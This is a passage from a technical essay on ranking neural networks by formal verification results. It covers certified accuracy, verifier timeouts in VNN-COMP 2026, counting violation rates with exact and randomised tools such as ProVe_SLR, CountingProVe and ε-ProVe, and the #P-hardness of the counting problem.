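This method filters candidates and doesn't need to rank them. Each property divides the pool into policies that pass and those that fail, so three properties can produce up to eight groups. If several policies pass all the essential tests, their identical verdicts are not a problem because the developer can choose among them by speed or path length.

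The argument of Marzari and colleagues concerns two networks that both violate the same property, so the success of this approach doesn't contradict it. Marzari, Corsi and Farinelli co-wrote both papers. The success does show that the argument depends on every candidate failing. When every candidate fails, as the three robot networks do with the obstacle ahead, a filter leaves nothing to choose from. Choosing the fastest of the three would ignore the difference between 21% and 28% of the region.

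Filtering also fails to rank some pairs of policies. Suppose one policy can collide but never loops, while another can loop but never collides. Each passes a test that the other fails, and the verdicts don't show which fault is worse. The developer has to judge that, and for a robot the collision is probably worse.

### Adding up many verdicts

The best reply to the argument is that verifiers can check more than one property. Checking a hundred properties gives each network a score out of a hundred, which can distinguish between networks even though each verdict has only two values.

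Researchers already rank image classifiers this way, by certified accuracy. For each test image, the property to verify is that the network assigns the correct class to every image that differs from the original by at most ε in each pixel value. With ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verdict is "holds", so on a test set of 10,000 images it can take 10,001 different values.

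Verdicts can rank networks when the application supplies enough properties to check, but a single verdict or a handful can't. Image classifiers come with thousands of test images, each of which can supply a property and is an example of what the network will meet in use. ACAS Xu has no comparable set. The four properties that Isac and colleagues checked on every network would give a score from 0 to 4, and a network that fails φ2 on 0.15% of the property's input region would lose the same point as one that fails on 2.20%.

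Certified accuracy has the same weakness within each image. An image doesn't count as certified if even one perturbed version is misclassified, however many others are. Suppose two classifiers each fail to be robust on 30% of test images. In the first, 0.1% of the perturbed versions of each such image cause an error, and in the second, 90% do. Both have a certified accuracy of 70%, but if the perturbations are random, their error rates are 0.03% and 27%.

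Whether this is a defect depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker who can search for the worst perturbation will fool both classifiers on the same 30% of images, so certified accuracy is the right score for that threat. Random sensor noise rarely produces the worst case, so for noise the share of perturbed images that each classifier gets wrong matters more.

### Timeouts in the 2026 certified-training benchmark

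Verdicts can be added up only if the verifier reaches them, and because verification is NP-complete, some may take longer than anyone is willing to wait. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which this happened often enough to put the rankings in doubt.

Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, used certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. The six networks form three pairs, each with a standard convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it. Two pairs classify CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the third classifies TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 test images on each network. It ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000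 cases.

The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the score if every timeout were really a "holds".

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
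| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

This calculation assumes that timeouts count as uncertified. Ladner and colleagues list them in a separate column without stating the rule, but no other reading fits the definition of certified accuracy, which requires a proof, and a timeout provides none. Even if the certified figures did include the timeouts, one would subtract the timeouts instead of adding them, and the possible ranges would still overlap in all three pairs.

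So the timeouts leave the order of all three pairs open, though not equally. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN-7 leads by 5.76 percentage points, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. The wide network would overtake CNN-7 if the property actually held in the same fraction of each network's timeouts and that fraction was above about 74%. This is quite possible, because a timeout means that the verifier found no violation in 1,000 seconds.

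The other two rankings look less likely to change. At 8/255, CNN-7 leads by 0.89 points, or 89 images, and the two networks have almost the same number of timeouts. The wide network could take the lead only if at least two-thirds of its timeouts were "holds" and hardly any of CNN-7's were. On TinyImageNet, the wide network leads by 0.54 points and also has more timeouts, so its lead would grow if the same fraction were "holds" for both. CNN-7 could overtake it only if a much larger fraction of CNN-7's timeouts were "holds".

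A longer time limit would settle some of these cases, but the 2,994 timeouts alone used about 35 days of running time, and some questions might take many times longer than 1,000 seconds. Reporting the timeouts next to the certified accuracy, as Ladner and colleagues do, takes no extra running time. Readers can then see whether the networks' possible ranges overlap. If two ranges don't overlap, later verdicts can't change the order of those networks on those test images.

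### Robust or merely easy to verify

An image counts toward certified accuracy only if the network is robust on it and the verifier can prove this within the time limit. A developer can therefore raise the score by making a network more robust or by making its existing robustness easier to prove.

Another benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks that all have seven layers of 250 ReLU units. Researchers trained them in three ways: standard training, a method based on interval bounds, and a method based on sets of inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the last two improve robustness and are also meant to make later verification easier. If certified accuracy is higher after such training, we can't tell from that figure how much of the gain comes from greater robustness and how much from easier verification.

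For some purposes this doesn't matter. A regulator who demands a proof can't use robustness that nobody can demonstrate. Kaulen similarly argues that better certified training has limited practical value if verifiers can't establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. On this view, ease of verification is a merit in its own right, and certified accuracy should include it.

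The score becomes a problem when people read it as a measure of how the network behaves. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 could be more robust than CNN-7 and still rank below it because it is harder for α,β-CROWN to verify. A faster verifier could reverse the order without any change to either network. The choice of verifier matters a good deal. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN proved that the property held in 1,982 cases, while PyRAT, which entered the same number of benchmarks, did so in 1,586.

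A score based on verdicts also includes the verifier's mistakes. If an unsound verifier wrongly answers "holds", the network's certified accuracy goes up. The organisers counted 94 results from another entrant, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 955 from Agate, an early prototype.

The choice of questions can also distort the score. For the competition, Kaulen selected ten questions per network from the full set of 10,000, including three on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. Including these hard cases makes the selection a good test of verifiers. But timeouts make up 30% of the selection and only 5% of the full set, so its share of "holds" verdicts would be a poor estimate of certified accuracy.

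### The choice of perturbation size

Certified accuracy also depends on the perturbation size ε, and a ranking at one ε may not hold at another. Suppose one classifier is robust on 90% of images up to ε = 1/255 and on none beyond that, while another is robust on 60% of images up to 4/255. The first ranks higher at 1/255 but lower at 2/255.

The certified-training results show that the order of two real networks by certified accuracy can change with the size of the region. At ε = 0 the region is just the test image, so certified accuracy equals standard accuracy. The wide network in the 2/255 pair leads there, by 85.37% to 83.54%, but at 2/255 it trails by 60.28% to 66.04%. The order also reverses in the 8/255 pair, while on TinyImageNet the wide network leads at both sizes. Timeouts leave the order of the networks' actual robustness at 2/255 and 8/255 open, so the reversals are certain only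 for what α,β-CROWN could prove.

CNN-7 leads by 5.76 points in one pair of networks and by 0.89 in the other. Kaulen trained separate networks for 2/255 and 8/255, four in all, so the results can't be compared across the two sizes.

Developers could avoid choosing a single ε by finding, for each image, the largest perturbation that the network withstands. A network that is robust at one size is also robust at every smaller size, so each verdict can halve the range of candidates. Eight verdicts are enough to search all the sizes from 0 to 255 steps. Plotting the results for all the images gives a curve of certified accuracy at every size. If one network's curve is above another's at every size, that network ranks higher. If the curves cross, the developer has to decide which sizes matter, for example by measuring how much noise the camera produces. Timeouts make the curves uncertain too,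 and eight verdicts per image take more computation than one.

### Verdicts on parts of a region

The same idea can help with a property that has no test set. A developer can divide the region into smaller parts and run the verifier on each. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts, the verifier finds violations in one part for ReLU(x) − 0.001 and in nine for ReLU(x) − 0.9, so the two networks no longer tie.

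The count is still crude, because a part is marked "violated" even if nearly all of it is safe. For ReLU(x) − 0.001, one violated part in ten suggests a violation rate of 10%, when the true rate is 0.1%. With 1,000 parts, the counts for the two networks are 1 and 900, which match the true shares exactly. But these networks have only one input, whereas the region of φ2 has five dimensions. Cutting each dimension into 1,000 parts would produce 10¹⁵ boxes, each requiring a separate verifier query.

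## Counting violations instead of asking whether one exists

Most of those 10¹⁵ boxes would be unnecessary, because a network often behaves the same way across large areas of a region. A program can leave those areas whole and divide only the ones that contain both violations and safe inputs. Adding up the violating parts then gives the share of the region that breaks the property.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), introduced this share as a measure of safety and called it the violation rate. They worked on controllers trained by trial and error, which developers usually judge by total reward or by how often the task succeeds. To these scores they added simple rules of behaviour. In one example, a drone has an obstacle within 0.07 metres on its right and free space elsewhere, and the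 rule is that it must turn left. Such a rule covers so many situations that trained networks rarely obey it in all of them, so a verifier usually answers "violated". (The 2021 paper uses SAT for a property that holds, the reverse of the later convention.)

Other researchers had been counting violations since 2019, but only for binarized networks, whose weights and activations each take one of two values. Developers can convert an ordinary network into a binarized one, but Marzari and colleagues point out that the conversion generally doesn't preserve violations. A count for the converted network can be wrong for the original. In 2023 they defined the counting problem for ordinary networks and named it #DNN-Verification.

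### Counts and volumes

As before, P(x) means that the input x lies in the region, and Q(N(x)) means that the network's output breaks the condition. The set of violations is

Γ = {x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}.

#DNN-Verification is the problem of computing |Γ|, the number of inputs in this set. The violation rate divides that number by the number of inputs in the region:

violation rate = |Γ| / |{x : P(x)}|.

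This fraction makes sense only if the region contains finitely many inputs. Marzari and colleagues therefore place the inputs on a grid, such as the multiples of 0.01. They argue that this loses nothing in practice, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. In their later study of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues instead recommend allowing all real numbers and comparing volumes rather than counts, since a continuous region can contain infinitely many violations.

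The two versions nearly agree on a fine grid but can differ a lot on a coarse one. The network ReLU(x) − 0.001, which must output at least 0 for x from 0 to 1, violates this requirement on 0.1% of the interval. On the multiples of 0.01, the only violation is x = 0, which is one point in 101, or about 1%. The spike network has no violations on this grid, even though its property fails.

### Splitting until each part is all safe or all unsafe

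The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses a complete verifier to check whether the region contains a violation and whether it contains an input that meets the condition.

- If there is no violation, the region adds nothing to the count.
- If there is no safe input, every input in the region counts as a violation.
- If there are both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the two questions for each half.

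ReLU(x) − 0.9 violates the same property for every x below 0.9. The interval from 0 to 1 contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the algorithm cuts it at 0.5. The left half contains only violations and adds 0.5 to the total. The right half is mixed, and cutting it at 0.75 adds another 0.25. The next cut, at 0.875, adds 0.125. The algorithm then cuts the last eighth at 0.9375 and finds that everything above this point is safe. The violation rate must therefore lie between 0.875 and 0.9375.

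Further cuts narrow this range but never close it, because repeated halving never produces a cut at exactly 0.9. The algorithm would therefore run forever on real-valued inputs, but on a grid it stops once each part contains a single point, if not sooner. ProVe, the tool Corsi and colleagues built in 2021, instead limits the splitting with a precision setting, so the rate it reports may be slightly too high.

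Marzari and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on their two-input network, whose output must be at least 0 on the unit square. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The algorithm finds violations at 8,951 of them, a rate of 87.7%.

The algorithm also lists the boxes that contain only violations. Developers could use this list to block unsafe actions while the system runs, or add inputs from those boxes to the training data. In *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), Marzari treats locating the unsafe regions as a separate problem from counting violations.

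A program searching for a violation can stop once it finds one, but a program counting violations has to determine which parts of the whole region are safe and which are unsafe. Most of the work is along the boundary between the two. If the program halves each of d dimensions k times, the boundary typically passes through roughly 2^(k(d−1)) boxes. With k = 7, the boxes are slightly narrower than 0.01, and the boundary passes through about 130 of them for two inputs and about 270 million for five.

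### Why the count is #P-complete

The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. The four-variable formula used in the 3-SAT reduction has ten satisfying assignments, so the answer to the NP question is "yes" and the answer to the #P question is ten. A counting problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and every problem in #P reduces to it. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of 3-SAT formulas is #P-complete.

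Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since any count above 0 means "yes", and it is probably much harder. A theorem that Seinosuke Toda published in 1991 implies that a polynomial-time method for #P problems would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the search for backdoor triggers, in polynomial time. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, satisfiability is in P for formulas with only two literals in each clause, but counting their satisfying assignments is still #P-complete.

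To prove that counting violations is hard, Marzari and colleagues needed a reduction that preserves the number of solutions, because an ordinary reduction may turn one solution into many. They took the network that Katz and colleagues built from a 3-SAT formula and assumed that every input is 0 or 1. On such inputs the gadgets work correctly, so satisfying assignments and violations correspond one to one. A program that counts violations therefore also counts satisfying assignments. The problem is also in #P, because a violation on a grid is a short string of digits that can be checked by running the network.

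Marzari and colleagues add that a grid of inputs would extend the proof to a wider range of values. But the network they describe gives the wrong count on a grid that includes ½, because the input whose values are all ½ counts as a violation whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange's one-hidden-layer network gives the correct count on any grid that includes 0 and 1, because its only violations in the unit cube are the satisfying assignments. The theorem therefore holds on such grids, however fine.

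The violation rate of that network, unlike the count, depends heavily on the grid. For the example formula, if each of the four input values is 0 or 1, ten of the 16 possible inputs are violations, a rate of 62.5%. With steps of 0.01, there are 101⁴ = 104,060,401 possible inputs and still only ten violations, about one in ten million.

### Why real inputs need a different proof

With real inputs, the ten violations are isolated points with a total volume of 0. Every satisfiable formula produces only isolated violations, and an unsatisfiable formula produces none, so the volume is 0 in both cases. This reduction therefore doesn't show that computing the volume is hard.

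The margin in the construction is large enough to lower the limit to n/2 − ½. Each satisfying assignment then has a small region of violations around it, and an unsatisfiable formula still produces no violations. The volume of violations is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so computing it is NP-hard.

The regions around different assignments can differ in size, so dividing the total volume by the volume of one region doesn't give the number of assignments. For a formula with the single clause (a or b or c), the region around (1, 1, 1) has a volume of 8/384. The region around (1, 0, 0) has a volume of only 7/384, because the clause unit switches on when a falls too far below 1. The difficulty of counting assignments therefore doesn't imply that the volume is as hard to compute.

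### Polytopes inside a network

The stronger result comes from geometry. A polytope is the equivalent of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions. One can describe it by a list of inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where aᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. These inequalities translate directly into a network with one hidden layer:

Σᵢ ReLU(aᵢ·x − bᵢ).

Each unit is 0 if x meets its inequality and positive otherwise, so the output is 0 exactly when x lies in the polytope. Let the region be the unit cube, and let the property require an output above 0. The violations are the points in both the polytope and the cube. Since the cube has volume 1, the violation rate is the volume of this intersection.

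Dyer and Frieze proved in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (1988) that computing such volumes exactly is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign replaced by a plus. Valiant had already shown that computing the permanent is #P-hard, so computing the exact violation rate with real inputs is also #P-hard. It isn't #P-complete, because the answers to #P problems are whole numbers and a volume is usually a fraction.

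We can decide whether the same network is safe by solving a single linear program, which checks whether any point in the cube meets all the inequalities. So a network can be easy to verify even though its exact violation rate is hard to compute.

A single inequality is enough to make exact counting hard. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) explains that Dyer and Frieze's proof already covers the unit cube cut by one flat boundary. The network then needs only one unit, ReLU(a·x − b), and even the ReLU can be dropped, because a·x − b is at most 0 for exactly the same inputs. Without the ReLU, if all the weights are positive, the lowest output is −b, at the corner where every input is 0. The property holds if b is negative and fails otherwise, so checking the sign of b gives the verdict. Computing the exact violation rate is still #P-hard.

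Boetius and colleagues prove that their method converges to the true rate if outputs exactly at the limit have zero probability. The sum of ReLUs breaks this assumption because its output is exactly 0 throughout the polytope. The version without a ReLU satisfies it because that network is linear and reaches the limit only on a flat surface, which has no volume.

### How a volume hides a count

For positive weights a₁, ..., aₙ, the volume of the part of the cube where a·x ≤ b is

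1/(n!·a₁·a₂·...·aₙ) × Σ_S (−1)^|S| · max(0, b − a(S))ⁿ.

The sum has one term for each subset S of the inputs, so with 100 inputs it has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S and a(S) is their total weight. For x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, the four subsets have total weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the area is (2² − 1² − 0² + 0²)/4 = ¾.

Computing this volume is hard by any method, not only by the long formula, because a shortcut would also give a fast way to count the subsets whose total weight stays within a given limit, which is a #P-complete problem. If the weights are whole numbers, the same subsets contribute as b increases from one whole number towards the next, so the sum is a polynomial in b. Each of these subsets contributes +bⁿ if it has an even number of inputs and −bⁿ if it has an odd number. The coefficient of bⁿ is therefore the number of even-sized subsets with weight at most b, minus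 the number of odd-sized ones. In the example, when b is between 2 and 3, the sum is b² − (b − 1)² − (b − 2)² = −b² + 6b − 5. The coefficient of b² is −1 because there is one even-sized subset (the empty one) and two odd-sized ones.

Computing the volume for n + 1 values of b determines the polynomial and this coefficient. To stop even and odd subsets from cancelling, one first adds the same large number to every weight, so that any subset of k inputs weighs less than any subset of k + 1. One can then choose b so that the sum includes all the smaller subsets, whose number is known, and only those subsets of size k that were within the original limit. The coefficient then gives the number of these size-k subsets, and repeating this for each k gives the full count.

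This argument works only if the shortcut is exact. Gunluk gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the same volume to any chosen relative error. But unless P = NP, no such algorithm can work for every ReLU network, because it would distinguish a volume of 0 from a positive one.

Limiting the number of ReLU units makes verification easy but not exact counting, as the linear network shows. Limiting the number of inputs does help, because if the depth is also fixed, a program can list the network's linear pieces in polynomial time. The violations in each piece form a polytope. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* describes how to find a polytope's volume by cutting it into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and adding up their volumes. This takes polynomial time when the dimension is fixed. The #P-hardness proof needs an unlimited number of inputs,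 so it doesn't apply to the five-input ACAS Xu networks, but they may still have too many pieces for the calculation to be practical.

### Running times of exact counters

Marzari and colleagues first tested exact counting on networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. In December 2023, they published a faster version of ProVe, ProVe_SLR. In both papers, they stopped runs after 24 hours.

| Networks | Inputs | ReLU units | Plain exact counting | ProVe_SLR |
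|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small test networks | 2 | 64 | 3 h 16 min to 3 h 54 min | – |
| Three small test networks | 5 | 64 | over 24 h | – |
| One small test network | 10 | 64 | over 24 h | – |
| ACAS Xu N5,8 | 5 | 300 | over 24 h | 4 h 35 min |
| ACAS Xu N4,3 | 5 | 300 | over 24 h | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu N4,9 | 5 | 300 | over 24 h | 12 h 21 min |
| Three robot controllers | 9 | 32 | over 24 h | 3 h 12 min to 4 h 20 min |
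| One larger robot controller | 13 | 128 | over 24 h | 5 h 41 min |

The running times for two inputs reflect the method more than the difficulty of the problem. A grid with steps of 0.001 has about a million points in the unit square, and a computer can run a network this small on all of them in seconds. Even with real-valued inputs, each layer of 32 units cuts a linear piece of the square into at most 529 parts, so the whole network has at most 529² = 279,841 linear pieces, and computing the areas of that many polygons is routine.

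Splitting helps when there are too many inputs to try one by one, because it can settle a large box of inputs in one step. Boetius and colleagues saw this on networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Trying every combination of input values was faster than their branch-and-bound method with up to three input variables, but slower with more. With eight variables, there were 2.4 billion combinations.

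ProVe_SLR saves time by computing bounds on the outputs over a box instead of running two full verification queries. If the bounds show that every output breaks the condition, or that none does, the box is settled. Otherwise the program halves it. Tighter bounds mean fewer halvings, so the program tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. For example, in the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1, each unit is at most 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for the output. ProVe_SLR would instead bound the units above by the lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When it adds these lines, x cancels, leaving a bound of 1, the true maximum. The program also uses a graphics processor to check many boxes at once.

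Marzari and colleagues report that ProVe_SLR cut the average time on the three ACAS Xu networks by 64.3%. The real saving is larger, because the plain method exceeded the 24-hour limit every time and the 64.3% is calculated from that limit.

Counting violations can be slow even when the violation rate is low. Of the three ACAS Xu networks, N4,9 has the fewest violations and took the longest, though three networks are too few to establish a pattern. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds to return each "violated" verdict on φ2. ProVe_SLR averaged about eight and a half hours per network. At that pace, ranking all 32 clear violators of φ2 by their exact rates would take the same computer more than eleven days.

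## Bounding or estimating the violation rate

A developer can rank networks without knowing their exact violation rates. To put N4,3 ahead of N5,8, the developer only has to know that N4,3 violates φ2 on less than, say, 1.9% of the region and N5,8 on more. Intervals can establish this with much less computation than an exact count. If one network's interval lies entirely below another's, and both intervals contain the true rates, the first network has the lower rate. The available methods differ mainly in how strongly they guarantee that the intervals contain the true rates.

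### Random sampling

The cheapest method is ordinary testing with random inputs. A tester draws n inputs from the region, each with equal probability, and runs the network on all of them. The share of violations in the sample is an estimate of the violation rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a large error. The estimate misses the true rate by t or more with probability at most

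2e^(−2nt²).

To keep this probability down to some small δ, we set 2e^(−2nt²) = δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(2/δ) is about 5.3. For an error of at most 0.35 percentage points, t is 0.0035 and 2t² is 0.0000245. Dividing 5.3 by 0.0000245 gives about 216,000 samples.

This is enough to separate N4,3 from N5,8, whose exact rates are 1.43% and 2.20%. If each estimate is within 0.35 points of the truth, N4,3's is at most 1.78% and N5,8's is at least 1.85%, so the estimates rank the two networks correctly. To separate them without knowing the exact rates, a developer needs estimates more than 0.70 points apart, so that the intervals around them don't overlap. With 216,000 samples per network, the estimates are that far apart about 96% of the time, and a somewhat larger sample makes this nearly certain.

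The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of inputs, units or layers, although each run takes longer on a larger network. Lowering the chance that the estimate misses its margin of error from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only about four times as many samples. Greater precision increases the sample size faster, because just halving the margin also takes four times as many.

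In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) used estimates from a million sampled inputs as a benchmark for their own method. Sampling took about half a second per ACAS Xu network. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error with a million samples is at most 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence. Their estimates for N4,9, N4,3 and N5,8 were 0.15%, 1.44% and 2.26%, close to the exact rates. The gap of 0.06 points for N5,8 is about four times the typical sampling error, so either the estimate or the exact rate may be slightly off, but both rank the three networks in the same order.

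### Ranking many networks at once

The chances of error add up when a developer compares many networks. With 32 networks and a 1% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be as high as 32%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer can allow each network a 1/32% chance of error, which widens the intervals from ±0.16 to ±0.21 percentage points.

By this standard, the million-input samples are enough to rank about 360 of the 496 pairs of networks that clearly violate φ2. Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary here, because it also covers rates near 50%, where estimates vary most. Intervals based on the binomial distribution are narrower at the low rates observed, and they rank about 460 pairs. Most of the remaining pairs are among seven networks with estimates between 1.78% and 1.86%, whose order may not matter much.

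### When the sample contains no violations

If the true violation rate is p, the probability that n samples contain no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. When we find none, we can rule out with 95% confidence every rate for which this probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. A hundred samples without a violation therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and a million show that it is probably below 0.0003%.

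This limit stays above 0 however many clean samples we draw, so sampling can't replace a "holds" verdict. It also can't rank networks whose violations are too rare to appear in the sample. If one network fails on one input in a hundred million and another on one in ten million, we will most likely find no violation in either with a million samples. Such ties are a real possibility, given the small clusters of violations that Corsi and colleagues found.

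### Additive and relative error

Hoeffding's inequality limits the additive error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true rate. An error of 0.35 percentage points is small if the true rate is 20%, but it makes the estimate useless if the true rate is 0.001%. A limit on the relative error would instead require the estimate to be within, for example, 10% of the true rate.

An estimate guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the true violation rate would be 0 exactly when the true rate is 0, and telling a rate of 0 from a positive one is as hard as the original verification problem. As Marzari and colleagues note for the equivalent problem of counting safe inputs, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor unless P = NP. Randomised algorithms face a similar barrier, since a polynomial-time one would put NP inside BPP.

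The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas show how sampling can be fast even though verification is NP-complete. When the limit on the output is n/2 − ½, the coordinates of each violation differ from those of one of the cube's 2ⁿ corners by at most ½ in total. The regions that meet this condition have a combined volume of 1/n!, so the violation rate for a formula with 100 variables is at most about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. An estimate of 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.35 points whether or not the formula is satisfiable, and the additive guarantee doesn't help determine which is the case.

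Sampling can estimate the violation rate p with a small relative error if p isn't too low. By a standard bound, about 1,600/p samples are enough for a relative error of 10% with 99% confidence. This is about 111,000 samples for N4,3, and 1.6 trillion for a rate of one in a billion.

### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues developed a more elaborate randomised method, CountingProVe, in the paper that defined the counting problem. It cuts the region down until an exact counter can handle what is left, then scales the result back up. One run works as follows:

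1. Sample violations in the current box, and find their median along one of the input dimensions.
2. Cut the box at the median, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
3. Toss a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the exact counter can finish the remaining box within a short time limit.
5. Multiply the violations in that box, as a share of the original region, by 2 for each cut. Then multiply by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety factor.

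The network ReLU(x) − 0.9 violates its property for x below 0.9. A cut at 0.45 leaves violations of total length 0.45 on each side, so doubling gives the correct rate of 0.9, whichever side is chosen by coin flip. A poor cut at 0.5 leaves 0.5 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so the run returns either 1.0 or 0.8, and the average is still 0.9.

The proof depends on the average result. Each violation survives a coin toss with probability ½, wherever the cut falls, so it survives s cuts with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2^s exactly offsets this, so without the safety factor the average result equals the true rate. With the factor, it is 2^(−β) times the true rate.

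By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. One run therefore overshoots the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe makes t independent runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run overshoots. The probability of this is at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and 350 runs, so βt = 7 and the lowest result is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − 1/128, or about 99.2%.

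The program finds an upper bound in the same way, using safe inputs. If at least 96% of the region is safe, the violation rate is at most 4%. Poor cuts never invalidate these bounds but can make them very loose, so a fast method of this kind doesn't contradict the hardness of estimating the rate to within a given relative error.

### Results of CountingProVe

On three small networks with two inputs, CountingProVe took between 34 and 45 minutes, while exact counting took more than three hours. All of CountingProVe's intervals contained the exact rate. It also handled the networks with five and ten inputs that exact counting was too slow for. The ten-input network took five hours and had a violation rate between 74.25% and 77.23%.

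The safety factor strongly affects the width of the intervals. Marzari and colleagues tested several settings on a two-input network with an exact rate of 55.22%, keeping the confidence at 99%.

| β | Runs | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 s |

With β = 1.5, the factor 2^(−β) is 0.354, and 0.354 × 55.22% is 19.5%, almost exactly the lower bound in the table, so nearly all the width in that row comes from the safety factor rather than poor cuts.

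This is a problem when violations are rare. With β = 0.02, the factor is 0.986. Even if a network has no violations and every cut is perfect, CountingProVe can establish only that at least 98.6% of the region is safe, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.4%. This 1.4-point loss matters because the rates of the three ACAS Xu networks with known exact rates span only 2.05 percentage points.

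The full results for φ2 list 34 networks, with intervals that average 2.83 percentage points wide. The highest lower bound is 2.35%, for N2,7, and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%, for N3,2. All 34 intervals therefore include the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so CountingProVe doesn't establish which of any two networks has the lower violation rate, even after about four hours of computation per network.

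A smaller β would narrow the intervals. With β = 0.002, the unavoidable loss would fall from 1.4 to 0.14 points, but the same confidence would take 3,500 runs, or about 40 hours per network at the same speed. Marzari and colleagues point out that the runs could be done in parallel. But the method already needs many random samples just to place its cuts, and for the ACAS Xu networks they set this to three million per cut. Three million samples drawn from the whole region would be enough on their own to estimate the violation rate to within 0.09 points with 99% confidence.

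One of the 34 networks, N3,3, shouldn't be on the list, because α,β-CROWN found that the property holds for it, and VeriNet, another verifier, later confirmed this. α,β-CROWN also found that the property holds for N4,2. Removing these two from the 36 networks to which φ2 applies leaves 34, so the paper's count of violating networks may be right. The list may include N3,3 by mistake in place of N5,3, which is missing.

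### ε-ProVe

Sampling estimates how common violations are but doesn't divide the region into safe and unsafe parts. ε-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues compared with million-input samples, does both. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and marks the box as safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all are violations. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size. The share of the region outside the safe boxes gives an upper bound on the violation rate, because every input there counts as a possible violation.

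The guarantee uses the same reasoning as the limit of 3/n, with a stricter confidence level. If violations fill more than 0.5% of a box, the chance that 3,500 samples miss them all is at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Across 10,000 boxes, the chance of at least one such mistake is below 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, violations fill at most 0.5% of every box that ε-ProVe marks as safe.

A result of "100% safe" can therefore still mean a violation rate of up to 0.5%, and the other upper bounds need a similar allowance. In practice, the violation rates in the safe boxes seem to be lower than that. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 safe boxes for a two-input network and found violations in only two, filling 0.031% and 0.0488% of them.

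ε-ProVe's second guarantee is a minimum share of the safe area that it will find, which falls quickly as inputs are added. If the safe area divides into boxes at least k times as wide as the minimum size in each of d input dimensions, the method finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it. For k = 10, this is 33% with five inputs but only 0.7% with 22. The method far exceeded this minimum on robot controllers with 22 inputs. For one of them, it marked 64.72% of the region as safe in about a minute, compared with a sampling estimate of 67.59% for the total safe share.

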